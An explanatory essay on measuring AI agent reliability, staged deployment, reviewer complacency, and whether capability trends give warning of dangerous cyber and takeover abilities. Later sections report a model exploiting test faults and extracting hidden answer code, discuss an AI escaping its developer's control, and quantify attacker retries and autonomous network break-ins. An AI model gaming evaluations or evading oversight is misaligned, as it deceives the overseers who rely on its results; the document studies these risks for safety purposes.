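A robotaxi company can't check a ride afterwards and redo it if it went wrong. It could put a safety driver in the car, but a person who watches the whole ride costs about as much as one who drives, so the car saves almost no money until it is good enough to drive alone. Suppose doing without a driver saves $10 per ride and a serious crash costs $5 million. The car then breaks even at one serious crash in 500,000 rides, a success rate of 99.9998%. This failure rate is 12,500 times lower than the 2.5% at which checking stops being worth its cost in the $200 example.

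Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, said in his October 2025 interview that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. On the figures above, a car that completes 90% of its rides in a demonstration would still need almost five more nines.

Even if each nine of reliability takes the same work to achieve, proving it takes ten times as much driving as proving the last one. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the 3/q rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the driverless mileage of Waymo, Google's sister company, at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take a year and a half to show that the cars are safer, and 15 years to show that they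 are ten times safer. Companies therefore also compare less severe crashes, which are common enough to count sooner.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that volume, a 99.9% safety rate would mean about 1,500 unsafe rides in a month, while a 99.9999% rate would mean one or two.

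Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). That is a 20-fold reduction, or 1.3 nines. The public may still judge the cars by the number of crashes rather than the rate. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

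Driverless taxis can become available to a city's residents in a day, but they have spread gradually across the country. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo reached 13 metropolitan areas when it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026. If Waymo's safety figure is right, its cars passed the human standard some time ago, so reliability alone probably doesn't set the pace of expansion. Hubbard notes that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, so each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two, and even a tenfold drop in failures would not change that.

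## How should an organisation decide when to deploy an agent?

An organisation should test an agent on the organisation's own tasks, and deploy it when its completion rate is above the break-even rate by more than luck could explain. Published scores are a poor substitute for this test, because agents do much better at some kinds of work than at others. The organisation also has to run each task several times, because a single run can't show whether the agent succeeds every time.

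### Eight successes in a row

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this kind of consistency called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged across tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. The older measure pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts, suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, but not refund requests, where each customer gets only one attempt.

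τ-bench simulates customer service. A language model plays a customer who might want to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed, and the agent has to handle the request within the shop's rules. A program then compares the shop's database with the only correct outcome. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual result was much higher, which means that it was almost certain to succeed on some tasks and did badly on others. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-run rate. For GPT-4o that gives 41%, the chance that all seven further attempts succeed after a first success.

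Two agents with the same completion rate can need quite different treatment:

| Agent | One attempt | All of eight succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both fail about 100 requests in 1,000, so the break-even calculation gives the same result for both. But the organisation can learn which tasks the second agent fails and give those to people. Nobody can predict which requests the first agent will fail, though a check and a retry would fix most of the failures.

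Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same request. It matters most when a request recurs, as with a nightly report, or when two customers with identical claims should get the same answer. Pass^8 is easy to misread as the chance that eight different customers all get what they asked for. For GPT-4o that chance was 2%, because eight different requests will usually include a hard one.

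The chance that an agent will succeed in all of eight runs is also easy to miscalculate. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten test runs of a task. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of these contain only successes, so the estimate is 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, but this shortcut overestimates on average. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, the correct figure is 43%, while the shortcut's estimates from ten runs would average 55%.

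### The Princeton study of reliability

Researchers at Princeton tried to measure reliability more broadly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which first appeared in February, took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs go the same way
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with reworded requests and broken tools
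- predictability, or whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong
- safety, or how much harm its mistakes do

The latest version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The researchers used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. An organisation that writes its own test should expect similar mistakes and look for them first in the tasks that every agent fails.

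Accuracy improved steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and had more realistic confidence on average. But rewording a request still changed the results of many models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

The finding is compatible with rapidly rising completion rates, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, just like one that always succeeds, and an agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task scores 0.64 both before and after. The predictability score is also the same at 10% and 90% for an agent that gives its average success rate as its confidence on every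 task. These scores are useful in a deployment decision alongside the completion rate, but they can't replace it.

Predictability is probably the most valuable of the four to an organisation that wants to start early. An agent might succeed on 90% of tasks overall, but on 99% of the half where it is most confident and 81% of the other half. The organisation could stop checking the first half long before the agent was good enough to go unchecked on everything. The study found that agents had generally become better at telling their likely successes from their likely failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it. An organisation should therefore test an agent's confidence scores on its own tasks before relying on them.

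### Do agents need three nines, or five?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, their article about the study, that agents doing high-stakes autonomous work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

Whether a task needs reliability in this range depends on the cost of a failure. In the example with a $200 task and a $45 check, skipping the check requires 99.9% reliability if an uncaught failure costs about $45,000, and 99.999% if it costs about $4.5 million. Deleting a company's customer database could easily cost that much, but few mistakes in an internal report would. The Princeton researchers also accept a lower standard where a person reviews the output, and think this is why coding assistants spread despite their errors.

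They give three reasons why they could be wrong about reliability holding agents back. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Accuracy might become so high that the pattern of the remaining failures no longer matters. And reliability could be improving fast enough even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line through their results would reach 100% in three years. They reject the straight line because, like Karpathy, they expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard to achieve as the last.

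That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself imply a long wait. If the hazard is constant, each extra nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, or about a year at the pace METR measured in November 2026. With a falling hazard, which fits METR's data better, it takes about 20 months. An agent now at 99% on some task could then reach 99.9% in one or two years. However, METR can't yet measure even 99% horizons, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

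### How many runs a threshold takes

A pilot of 50 tasks can't show that an agent is 99% reliable. An agent that fails one task in 20 still has an 8% chance of completing all 50. By Lijo's rule, supporting a completion rate of s with 95% confidence takes about 3 / (1 − s) runs without a failure, and an agent at exactly s then has only a 5% chance of passing. The test can also allow a few failures if it is longer:

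| Completion rate to support | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

The tester has to choose a column before starting, because extending the test to 473 runs after seeing a failure in run 250 gives a poor agent an extra chance to pass.

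The shortest test, 299 runs without a failure, also rejects many good agents. An agent that is 99.5% reliable passes it only 22% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable passes 74% of the time. Allowing two failures in 628 runs raises those pass rates to 39% and 97%. If a false rejection means another year of doing the work by hand, the longer test is worth running.

At $50 per checked attempt, 2,995 runs would cost about $150,000. But an agent above its break-even rate saves money even when people check everything it does. An organisation can therefore collect the evidence while using the agent on real work with full checking, which is the main argument for deploying in stages.

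### When 300 runs are worth 30

The numbers in the table assume independent runs on tasks drawn at random from the work the agent will do. Repeated runs on the same task are not independent. Suppose an agent always fails on 5% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. If a tester picks 30 tasks and runs each ten times, there is a 21% chance that the sample includes none of the tasks the agent fails. The tester would then see 300 successes in a row and conclude that the agent is 99% reliable, when the true figure is 95%. With 300 different tasks, the chance of this mistake is about one in five million.

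If an organisation can run 300 attempts, trying 300 different tasks once each gives the most precise estimate of the completion rate. Trying 100 tasks three times each gives a less precise estimate but shows how consistent the agent is. It seems sensible to repeat tasks early on, while people are still working out which ones to delegate, and to switch to trying more tasks once each before removing the checks.

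Failures can also share a cause outside the agent. If a supplier changes the date format in its data, an agent that misreads the new format may get every order wrong that day. A test won't reveal this weakness if the format stays the same throughout, however many runs it includes. Rabanser and colleagues look for such weaknesses by reordering data fields and changing date formats, and an organisation can do the same with its own tools. It also needs enough people who can still do the work by hand, because they would have to take over the agent's whole workload at once.

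Gradual changes in the work can do as much damage. Suppose an agent answers 99% of a firm's tax questions correctly. Then a new law comes in, and a tenth of the questions are now of a new kind that the agent gets right only half the time. Its overall success rate falls to 94%, and failures become almost six times as common. The original test was accurate for the earlier questions, but it did not cover the new kind.

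### A pilot goes out of date

A failed pilot has a short shelf life when agents improve quickly. At METR's November 2026 pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The same tasks would then give these results a year later:

| Completion rate in the pilot | A year later, constant hazard | A year later, Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 56% |
| 25% | 87% | 71% |
| 50% | 93% | 84% |
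| 90% | 99% | 97% |

An organisation that gave up on an agent that failed nine times out of ten could find a year later that an agent can handle most of the same work. The table probably overstates how fast agents improve at untidy tasks, since agents at OpenAI took from March to November 2026 to go from 23% to 46% on research that staff delegated to them. But even at that slower pace, a year-old result is a poor reason not to test again.

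A successful pilot can also go out of date when the work or the model changes. Princeton University's *Key Findings* warn that an agent can be reliable on open-ended tasks and struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse, so a pass on one kind of work doesn't carry over to another. A new model can be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. The organisation should run both models on the same saved tasks and look at every task that went from success to failure, because the averages are too noisy to rely on. On 300 tasks, a rise in the success rate from 95% to 97% means nine failures instead of 15, which could easily be chance. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) estimates how much scores on a tool-use test vary when only the run or the prompt's wording changes.

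### Waiting, building ahead and retesting

The cheapest policy is to wait until agents are clearly good enough and then start. Waiting costs little at first, since in the $200 example each percentage point above the 25% threshold saves only $2 per task. But if a firm has 1,000 such tasks a month and the completion rate rises by three points a month, as it did for OpenAI's delegated research, the lost savings grow with the square of the delay. The firm loses about $12,000 if it is two months late, $108,000 if it is six months late, and $432,000 if it is a year late.

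Much of the delay comes from preparation. The firm has to connect the agent to its systems, limit what the agent can change and decide who takes over when it gets stuck. If this takes six months and costs $60,000, a firm that starts only when the agent passes will lose the $108,000. Starting six months earlier avoids this loss but wastes the $60,000 if the agent never becomes good enough. On these figures, starting early has the lower expected loss unless the chance that the agent never becomes good enough is above 64%.

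That chance depends on what the firm builds. Test tasks, automatic checks, activity logs and a way to undo mistakes will work with almost any later model, and cheaper checks also lower the break-even rate. A complicated procedure that works around the current model's weaknesses may be useless once the next model no longer has them.

The firm can work out when to switch by retesting at every major release. At $5 an attempt, a test of a hundred saved tasks costs $500 with automatic grading, compared with $5,000 if people check each result. Near a 25% success rate, the test is accurate to within about nine percentage points, or three months of progress in this example. That is accurate enough to decide when to start using the agent with full checking, but far too rough to decide when to stop checking.

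Frequent retesting also makes it more likely that an agent will eventually pass by luck. Suppose a test is meant to show that an agent is more than 99% reliable, and an agent that is exactly 99% reliable has a 5% chance of passing. If ten releases in a row are exactly 99% reliable, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The organisation should therefore repeat a successful test on fresh tasks before it removes any checks. It should also keep some tasks hidden from the people who adjust the agent's instructions, or they will end up fitting the agent to the test.

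### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health is deploying in stages an AI system that diagnoses acne from photographs and health questions and issues a first prescription. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the system issues it. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards every day. After that, doctors review only a sample each week. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser saying the second stage covers "the next approximately 500" patients, which would make about 600 across the first two stages.

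The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter conditions in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. At first, two doctors independently approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after doctors have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the system has never missed a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to hand the patient to a person. Doctors then review decisions weekly, and later check at least 10% of them each month. 100 patients would probably not provide hundreds of cases, so the press and the state may be describing different versions of the plan.

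The number of cases checked at each stage limits what that stage can establish. If doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 600 prescriptions without an error, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.5%. A serious harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 6% chance of appearing among those 600.

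The pilot deals with rare harms mainly by limiting what the system can do. The system can choose only from approved creams and gels for adults with mild or moderate acne, and it turns away pregnant patients. In terms of the cost formula, Utah has lowered the cost of an uncaught failure instead of waiting for the system to become more reliable. A severe adverse event must be reported to the regulator within 24 hours and returns the system to full review by doctors.

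Once doctors check only a sample, their job changes from preventing errors to noticing when errors become more common. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is harmful, a doctor who checks 10% will come across a harmful one about every ten months. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous" (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026). It is right, and episodic review is acceptable only if a missed error does little harm, as is usually the case with acne cream.

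### What counts as a success when doctors disagree?

An earlier Utah pilot had a problem that a larger sample could not solve. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, its doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals. In 97% of cases, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, though the state has since started an independent review.

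According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. If that rate is about 91%, a system as good as a doctor would probably fail a test that requires 95% agreement. In a third pilot, for psychiatric medication, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Rates that high are realistic only if the cases are very clear or the reviewers object only to decisions they consider unacceptable. It would be better to set the threshold on harmful errors and treat other disagreements as information. Doctronic already sorts disagreements by medical risk, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it rated none of those reported in the early months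 above "minor-to-moderate".

Utah also corrected a flaw in its rule for when Doctronic could move to the next stage. The rule originally required 250 prescriptions in total, and now requires 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, a group that made up 2% of renewals would have advanced after about five cases.

Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, so the state did not automatically advance it on schedule. But the medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 it sent a letter calling for an immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The board and the state now have a joint working group. Before the first stage begins, an organisation deploying an agent in-house would do well to involve the people who can veto it.

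### Why people check less as failures grow rare

Some of the decline in checking is sensible, because checks stop being worth the effort once failures are rare enough. The experienced Claude Code users who relied more on automatic approval also interrupted the agent more often. The danger is that people keep doing the checks but stop finding the errors.

Psychologists found long before AI agents that people often miss an automatic system's failures when its reliability is constant and they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft and step in whenever an automatic system missed an engine fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed the same, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When watching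 the engines was their only job, they caught nearly all of them. A reviewer who checks an agent's work between other tasks is in a similar position to the volunteers who had to fly the aircraft as well.

Rarity alone also makes errors harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If reviewers of an agent's work missed errors at the same rates, a tenfold fall in the agent's failure rate, from 10% to 1%, would still reduce undetected errors, but only about fivefold, from 1.6% of tasks to 0.3%.

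In studies of AI advice, the effect can be larger. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 recruiters advice from AIs of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Neither experiment involved agents carrying out long tasks, which give a reviewer far more to read and probably more temptation to skim.

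One remedy is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the agent's answer. This takes as much work as doing the task by hand, so it suits a small random sample. Another is to plant known errors, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into luggage scans. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 70%, and seven real errors found in the same batch suggest there were about ten. The estimate is rough, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from 46% to 88%. It also holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

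## Do smooth curves give warning of dangerous capabilities?

Smooth curves give some warning, but only to people who test for an ability while agents still nearly always fail at it. In simulated break-ins to company networks, partial scores showed that full success was close, but only about two months ahead. Forecasts based on the earlier trend predicted that success would come later than it did.

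### One curve, two conclusions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and takes over by combining its abilities in virus design, persuasion, and AI research. Critics objected that AI has improved gradually so far, so people would have warning before such a system arrived. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a version of this objection, though he accepted that the change could still happen within months or years.

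Defenders of the story replied to critics in 2026 that the danger depends on whether a system can reliably complete a whole task, such as outwitting the people who oversee it, rather than on its general skill. They argue that this reliability can change quickly even if general skill rises only a little every day. They cite coding agents, which by their account went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to transforming programming that November, and they expect persuasion, AI research and biology to follow.

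The book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, makes a similar argument from evolution. Human brains gradually grew to three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have gone to the moon. This is weak evidence about speed, because people had brains of roughly the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket.

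On the gradualist side, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "merely very powerful" AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. But the essay would call progress continuous even if that gap were short, so both sides can accept the same smooth curve and disagree only about how long the transition takes. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, agents take between 8 and 28 months to go from 10% to 90% on software tasks of a fixed length. That gives a government little time to respond, but it is long enough for several rounds of tests.

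The defenders also argue that the dangerous abilities all depend on general skill and may arrive close together. Suppose a takeover needs four independent abilities. If the success rate of each rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that all four work rises from 6% to 66%. But as with the steps of a task, needing more abilities delays success without making it more abrupt. If three are already reliable, the timing of success depends on the fourth, so testers learn most from tracking the weakest ability.

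Smooth curves give warning only if testers know which abilities to measure. An ability nobody has thought to test gives no warning, however slowly it grows, and this seems to be the best argument that danger could come suddenly.

### An attacker can live with failure

In the earlier example of a $200 task, a firm needed an agent to succeed 97.5% of the time before it could stop checking the work. Someone who wants a single success and can keep trying needs far less. If an attempt costs A and a success is worth W, another attempt pays when

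success rate > A / W

If each attempt costs $200 and a success is worth $100,000, misuse breaks even at a success rate of 0.2%. Under a constant hazard, agents would reach that rate about eight months before they reach 25%, where the firm starts delegating with full checks, and more than two years before they reach 97.5%. A boom in useful work is therefore a late warning of possible misuse.

Repeated attempts can expose an attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the target, which then shuts the attacker out for good. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts has only a 17% chance of getting in before it is shut out. But an attacker who doesn't care which company it breaches can move on to the next one, so alarms protect a single company better than they protect companies as a whole.

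An AI acting against its own developer may instead need high reliability, as the firm does, because the developer might shut it down after one failed escape. In that case, misuse by people would probably become practical first, and would itself be a warning.

### Finding an ability that mostly fails

Testers can exploit retries too. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

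pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is here the success rate for the whole task. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Testers get earlier warning if they make more attempts with each new model. A tester who makes 300 attempts per model has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success once the success rate reaches 1%. At the November 2026 pace and with a constant hazard, agents reach that rate about ten months before they succeed half the time. With ten attempts per model, the rate has to reach 26% for the same chance of detection, which happens three and a half months before agents succeed half the time.

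The attempts also have to be long enough. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with text limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. The larger limits substantially raised scores on several sets, including cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at the large limits, so a test with a small fixed limit can understate ability more with each generation. They also found that splitting the same budget among many short attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment, such as a computer system, so 300 short attempts could miss an ability that ten long ones would reveal.

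When full success is too rare to observe, testers can measure the stages separately. Suppose a task has four stages and an agent completes each 10% of the time when it starts from a correct version of the previous stage. Multiplying the four rates gives one full success in 10,000 attempts. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts at the full task for a 95% chance of seeing a success, but they could get a rough estimate of the success rate from 100 attempts at each stage, or 400 in total. This estimate may be too high, because starting each stage fresh removes the difficulty of a long task, as it did in Zhao's chains of calculations, but for a warning, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

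Researchers use a related method to forecast rare harmful answers. They estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each of many test questions, then extrapolate from the riskiest questions. Suppose that among 1,000 questions, the tenth-riskiest has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest has a one in 100,000 chance. If the highest risk keeps growing tenfold each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the riskiest of a million questions will have a chance of about 1%.

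*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on behaviours whose probability stayed below a set threshold on every test question but exceeded it on some questions in a larger set. The forecasts were good when the researchers chose the right shape for the tail of the distribution. Forecasts based on a log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the extremes and therefore severely underestimated the number of risky questions.

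*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the arithmetic of pass@k to a set of questions. If one question in 10,000 is riskier than some limit, and 10,000 users ask one question each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them asks such a question. Both works deal with single answers, so they are only a starting point for forecasting whether an agent can finish a long task.

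All these methods require the tester to recognise a real success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs, so a tester could not infer from it alone how far the model was from a threshold.

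### Sixteen steps out of 32

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Its harder successor, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The results come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, two later posts by the institute, and press reports:

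| Range | Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 |
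| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

On The Last Ones, the step score gave warning. If all steps are equally reliable and a run ends at its first fatal error, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a step reliability of about 95.3% and a completion rate of 22%. At that rate, ten runs in a row would fail about 9% of the time. The score therefore suggested in February 2026 that a full break-in was already within reach, although no run had achieved one. Mythos Preview's 22 steps correspond to a completion rate of 46%, which is compatible with three successes in ten.

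Two months later, Mythos Preview completed the range in three runs out of ten. By the same formula, its step error rate was about half that of Opus 4.6, so a model that looked incapable was one halving of the error rate away from this level of success.

An average can also mislead. It would still have been 16 if all ten runs had stopped at step 16, but the true completion rate might then have been zero because the agent lacked one skill needed to continue. It would also have been 16 if half the runs had finished and half had failed immediately. A tester who wants a forecast should therefore look at where each run stopped.

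A test result can also become outdated before the next model comes out. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished a second range, Cooling Tower, but the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts.

### Forecasts that came late

The AI Security Institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

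A rough calculation shows how little notice the trend would have given. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The date at which a successor should have completed a 20-hour task 30% of the time depends on the doubling time and on how success falls with length:

| Assumption | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
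| Constant hazard | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| METR's curve with GPT-5's slope | April 2027 | August 2026 |

Mythos Preview did it in April 2026, four months before the earliest of these dates and two years before the latest. Much of the error probably comes from the test conditions. When the institute measured horizons, it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, but it allowed up to 100 million on the range. Fixed conditions are good for measuring the pace of progress, but a forecaster who wants to predict when a capability will become dangerous has to use the conditions an attacker would have.

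The horizon test has also run out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more, even with the small token limit.

### From none to all on Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the clearest apparent jump. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the Zero Energy range, while both later models completed it in every finished run. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

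A jump from none to all may be smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, which establishes with 95% confidence only that its completion rate is above 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but if it had 12 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 22%. With a constant hazard, going from 22% to 76% takes 2.5 doublings of the time horizon, or nine months at the November 2026 pace. The two models came out less than five months apart. But Zhao's median estimate implies that success on a single task rises about twice as steeply as a constant hazard predicts, which would shorten the nine months to under five. The results are therefore just barely compatible with steady progress.

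They are also consistent with the models having gained a new skill. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Step scores could hardly have given the same warning here as on The Last Ones. The institute first used Zero Energy on models that could already complete it, and a network without a planned route has no obvious list of steps to count. Other tests did show partial ability in the older model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company compared the two models on complete attack scenarios and on real software and hardware:

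| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who had GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July would have known that it was well past the point of always failing. Testing a model on many different tasks gives earlier warning than running one task repeatedly, because the model will pass some tasks before others. Human difficulty labels don't reliably predict which tasks it will pass first, as GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

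When every run succeeds and the completion rate can't rise further, cost and time can still show progress. Constantin reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Completing Zero Energy doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, as Thesis9 explains. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that always passes may be capable of much more.

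### Thresholds written into safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks are policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI's framework has levels called High and Critical. It defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

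The definition gives no completion rate. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts might or might not qualify, depending on how one reads "can". Such a model is already dangerous if an attacker can retry, so the definition would be better if it stated the completion rate and the number of attempts.

OpenAI does leave a margin in another way, by acting before it has proof of danger. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it stepped up tests of its safeguards and security. A rule like this is stricter when there is little evidence, so a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards has to test the model more.

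However, OpenAI made this judgement about a model it had already built. The judgement left time to protect the public before release, but came too late to decide whether to create the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers tests for High and Critical biological capabilities and for High capability at AI self-improvement. The danger from self-improvement could begin while only the company is using the model, so a check just before release may be too late.

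### How short doubling times use up a margin

A margin is useful only if it lasts longer than the safeguards take to prepare. Suppose a developer needs six months to prepare, and that an agent becomes dangerous once it has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The developer then has to start at these horizons:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Horizon at which to start preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7-fold | 24 hours |
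| 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 17 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours |

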